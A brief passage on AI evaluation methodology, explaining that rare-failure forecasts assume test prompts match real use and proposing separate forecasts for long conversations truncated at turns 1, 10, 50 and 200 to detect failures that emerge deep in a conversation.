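These forecasts estimate how rare failures are, not how many steps it takes to reach them. They assume that test prompts come from the same source as prompts in real use. If every test prompt opens a new conversation, the forecast applies only to opening prompts, not to turn 50. To cover depth, researchers could take long conversations from real use, cut them off at turns 1, 10, 50 and 200, and make a separate forecast at each point. If the forecast risk rose with the turn number, they would have evidence of a deep failure before seeing it happen.
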